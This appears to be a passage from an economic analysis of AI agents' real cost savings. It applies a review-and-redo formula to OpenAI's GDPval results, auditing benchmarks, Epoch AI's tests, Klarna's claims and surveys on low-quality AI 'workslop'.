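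Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls 13-fold a year. Their study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared the cheapest ways to reach set scores in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that the effective price businesses paid for tokens had fallen 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic since August 1.

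But in the example, the agent's fee is only $2. If prices fell at Epoch AI's rate, it would be 15 cents after a year and about a penny after two. At a 95% success rate, the total cost would drop from $20 to $18.15 and then to $18.01. Cutting the check from ten minutes to eight would save more money than two years of falling prices would.

The fee is a small part of the total in many real cases as well. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), a proposed method for estimating the cost of software built with agents, cites Anthropic's figure of about $13 per developer per active day for typical Claude Code use. At $1 a minute, a developer costs $480 for an eight-hour day, so Claude Code adds less than 3%. At the company where developers doubled their pull requests, spending on Claude Code reached $856 a month per developer, or about 9% of the cost of a month's work at the same rate.

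El-Ramly points out, however, that computing can cost as much as labor or more when agents work largely on their own, and that one run of a task can use 30 times as many tokens as another. If the agent in the example cost $30 per task instead of $2, a year of falling prices would cut the total from $48 to about $20, most of which would again be for human time.

### OpenAI's estimates for GDPval

The best-known calculation of this kind is from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI models with experienced professionals on work from 44 occupations, such as legal, financial and engineering documents. On the 220 tasks used to estimate costs, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and less than a dollar of computing, making it 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper.

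They then added the time an expert would need to review the output, and to do the task by hand if the output wasn't good enough:

average time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time, which is its win rate. Review took 109 minutes on average, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes. The work took 404 minutes without GPT-5, so using it was only 1.12 times as fast.

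| Model | Win rate | Speed advantage, model alone | With review and redoing | Cost advantage, model alone | With review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

The models with higher win rates were slower and more expensive to run, yet they saved more time and money overall. GPT-4o looked by far the cheapest on its own, but using it would have made the work more expensive. Letting the expert ask GPT-5 for new attempts until one was good enough raised the model's speed advantage to 1.39 times and its cost advantage to 1.63 times, assuming every attempt had the same chance of success.

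The formula assumes that the expert starts again whenever the model's work is worse than an expert's, which is harsh. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic." If the expert had to redo only that share of the losing outputs, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, making the work 2.2 times as fast. Lijo puts the possible range at 1.12 to 3.56 times. The upper limit assumes that nothing needs redoing and the expert spends time only on review.

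The formula is also too generous in other ways. It counts no time for briefing because the tasks came with complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them. It also leaves out setup and undetected errors. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs were "catastrophic," which works out to nearly 2% of all its outputs, and the researchers acknowledge that such mistakes can be disproportionately expensive.

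Small improvements in quality save far more here than cheaper computing does. A prompt that had GPT-5 check its own files for errors raised its win rate by five percentage points. In the formula, that increase saves 20 minutes of an expert's time per task, while making GPT-5 free would save 76 cents.

### Newer models

*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports a win rate of 70.9% for a newer model, GPT-5.2, released that December. If review still takes 109 minutes and the model is as fast as GPT-5, the average time falls to 231 minutes and the advantage rises from 1.12 to 1.75 times. Halving the review time as well would raise it to 2.3 times. The advantage has grown a lot in a few months, but it is still far below 90 times.

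Auditing shows how much the result depends on the task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) had agents prepare workpapers, the documents in which auditors record their checks, and counted a workpaper as a strict pass only if it met the full standard. The last column is an estimate that assumes review takes the same share of the manual time as in GDPval (27%) and that a person redoes every workpaper that fails.

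| Workpaper | Time by hand | Agent's time | Average strict pass rate | Human time still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable | 4–6 hours | 9 minutes | 68% | 59% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes | 56% | 71% |
| Debt | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes | 52% | 75% |
| Accounts receivable | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes | 4% | 123% |

Accounts receivable has the largest advantage when only the agent's time is counted, about 40-fold, but it is also the only task in the table where using the agent would create work. The estimates are pessimistic because auditors can repair a nearly correct workpaper without starting again. AI can also do some of the repair. Average scores rose after every model's review, although some workpapers got worse.

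Epoch AI tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. But a manager would have rejected every one of their outputs or sent it back for changes, so a person still has to evaluate each output and fix its mistakes. Epoch AI did drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that all six models it covered still fell short of the standard in November.

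Faster agents don't necessarily save human time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer tasks at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If the supervisor does something else while the agent works, the 35 minutes saved per task are worth little. The higher success rate would save about $4 on a task that takes an expert an hour.

### Three public claims about savings

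When OpenAI released GDPval, it announced that the best models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that these figures cover only the models' running time and computing bills. OpenAI's own paper puts GPT-5's advantage at between 1.1 and 1.6 times once review is counted, so the hundredfold figure is wrong as a claim about replacing experts. A company could keep the full advantage by using the outputs without reviewing them. But if the ratings are typical, about 18% of GPT-5's outputs would be bad or catastrophic, and the saving of $360 per task would disappear if each of those did about $2,000 of damage.

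Anthropic's November 2025 estimate that AI cuts the time people need for their tasks by 80% holds up better. It concerns people working with AI rather than agents that replace them. An 80% cut would reduce an hour's task to 12 minutes, including any briefing and checking in the conversation. If the user spends another ten minutes checking the result elsewhere and an average of three minutes redoing failed work, the total is 25 minutes and the saving is 58%. The saving would disappear only if checking and redoing work outside the conversation took 48 minutes.

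Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in November 2025 that its customer service agent was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved it $60 million. The employee figure measures how much work the agent handles, without subtracting the time people spend taking over chats, reviewing them and maintaining the agent. If people spent one minute on this for every five that the agent saved, the net saving would be the work of 682 employees. The figure also leaves out the effect on customers. Earlier that year Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of its service, and the company began recruiting people again. Klarna probably still saves some work, since nobody has to read every chat to find out whether it worked, but outsiders can't confirm how much.

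### Work passed on to colleagues

Users may save time by not checking an agent's work and leaving a colleague to deal with the result. The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab call AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance "workslop." BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of 1,150 US desk workers had received some in the past month, and that dealing with each piece took about two hours. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers.

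People would have spent most of those two hours even if the sender hadn't used AI. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, told AB magazine that AI added about 20 minutes to each piece. Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the monthly cost to about $32 for each affected employee and the company's yearly cost from $9 million to about $1.5 million. Even these lower figures depend on people's own estimates of their time and pay, and on their guesses about which work came from AI. BetterUp also sells coaching to employers, so it has an interest in the problem. Like Glean's survey, this one covered AI in general, not only agents.

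It is easier to establish who sends workslop to whom than what it costs. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admitted to sending it at least some of the time, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received.

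If 15.4% of the agent's results in the example each took a colleague on the same wage an extra 20 minutes, the average cost per task would rise from the $20 that the user sees to about $23. It would rise to about $38 if the colleague would otherwise have spent no time on those results, because the full two hours would then count.
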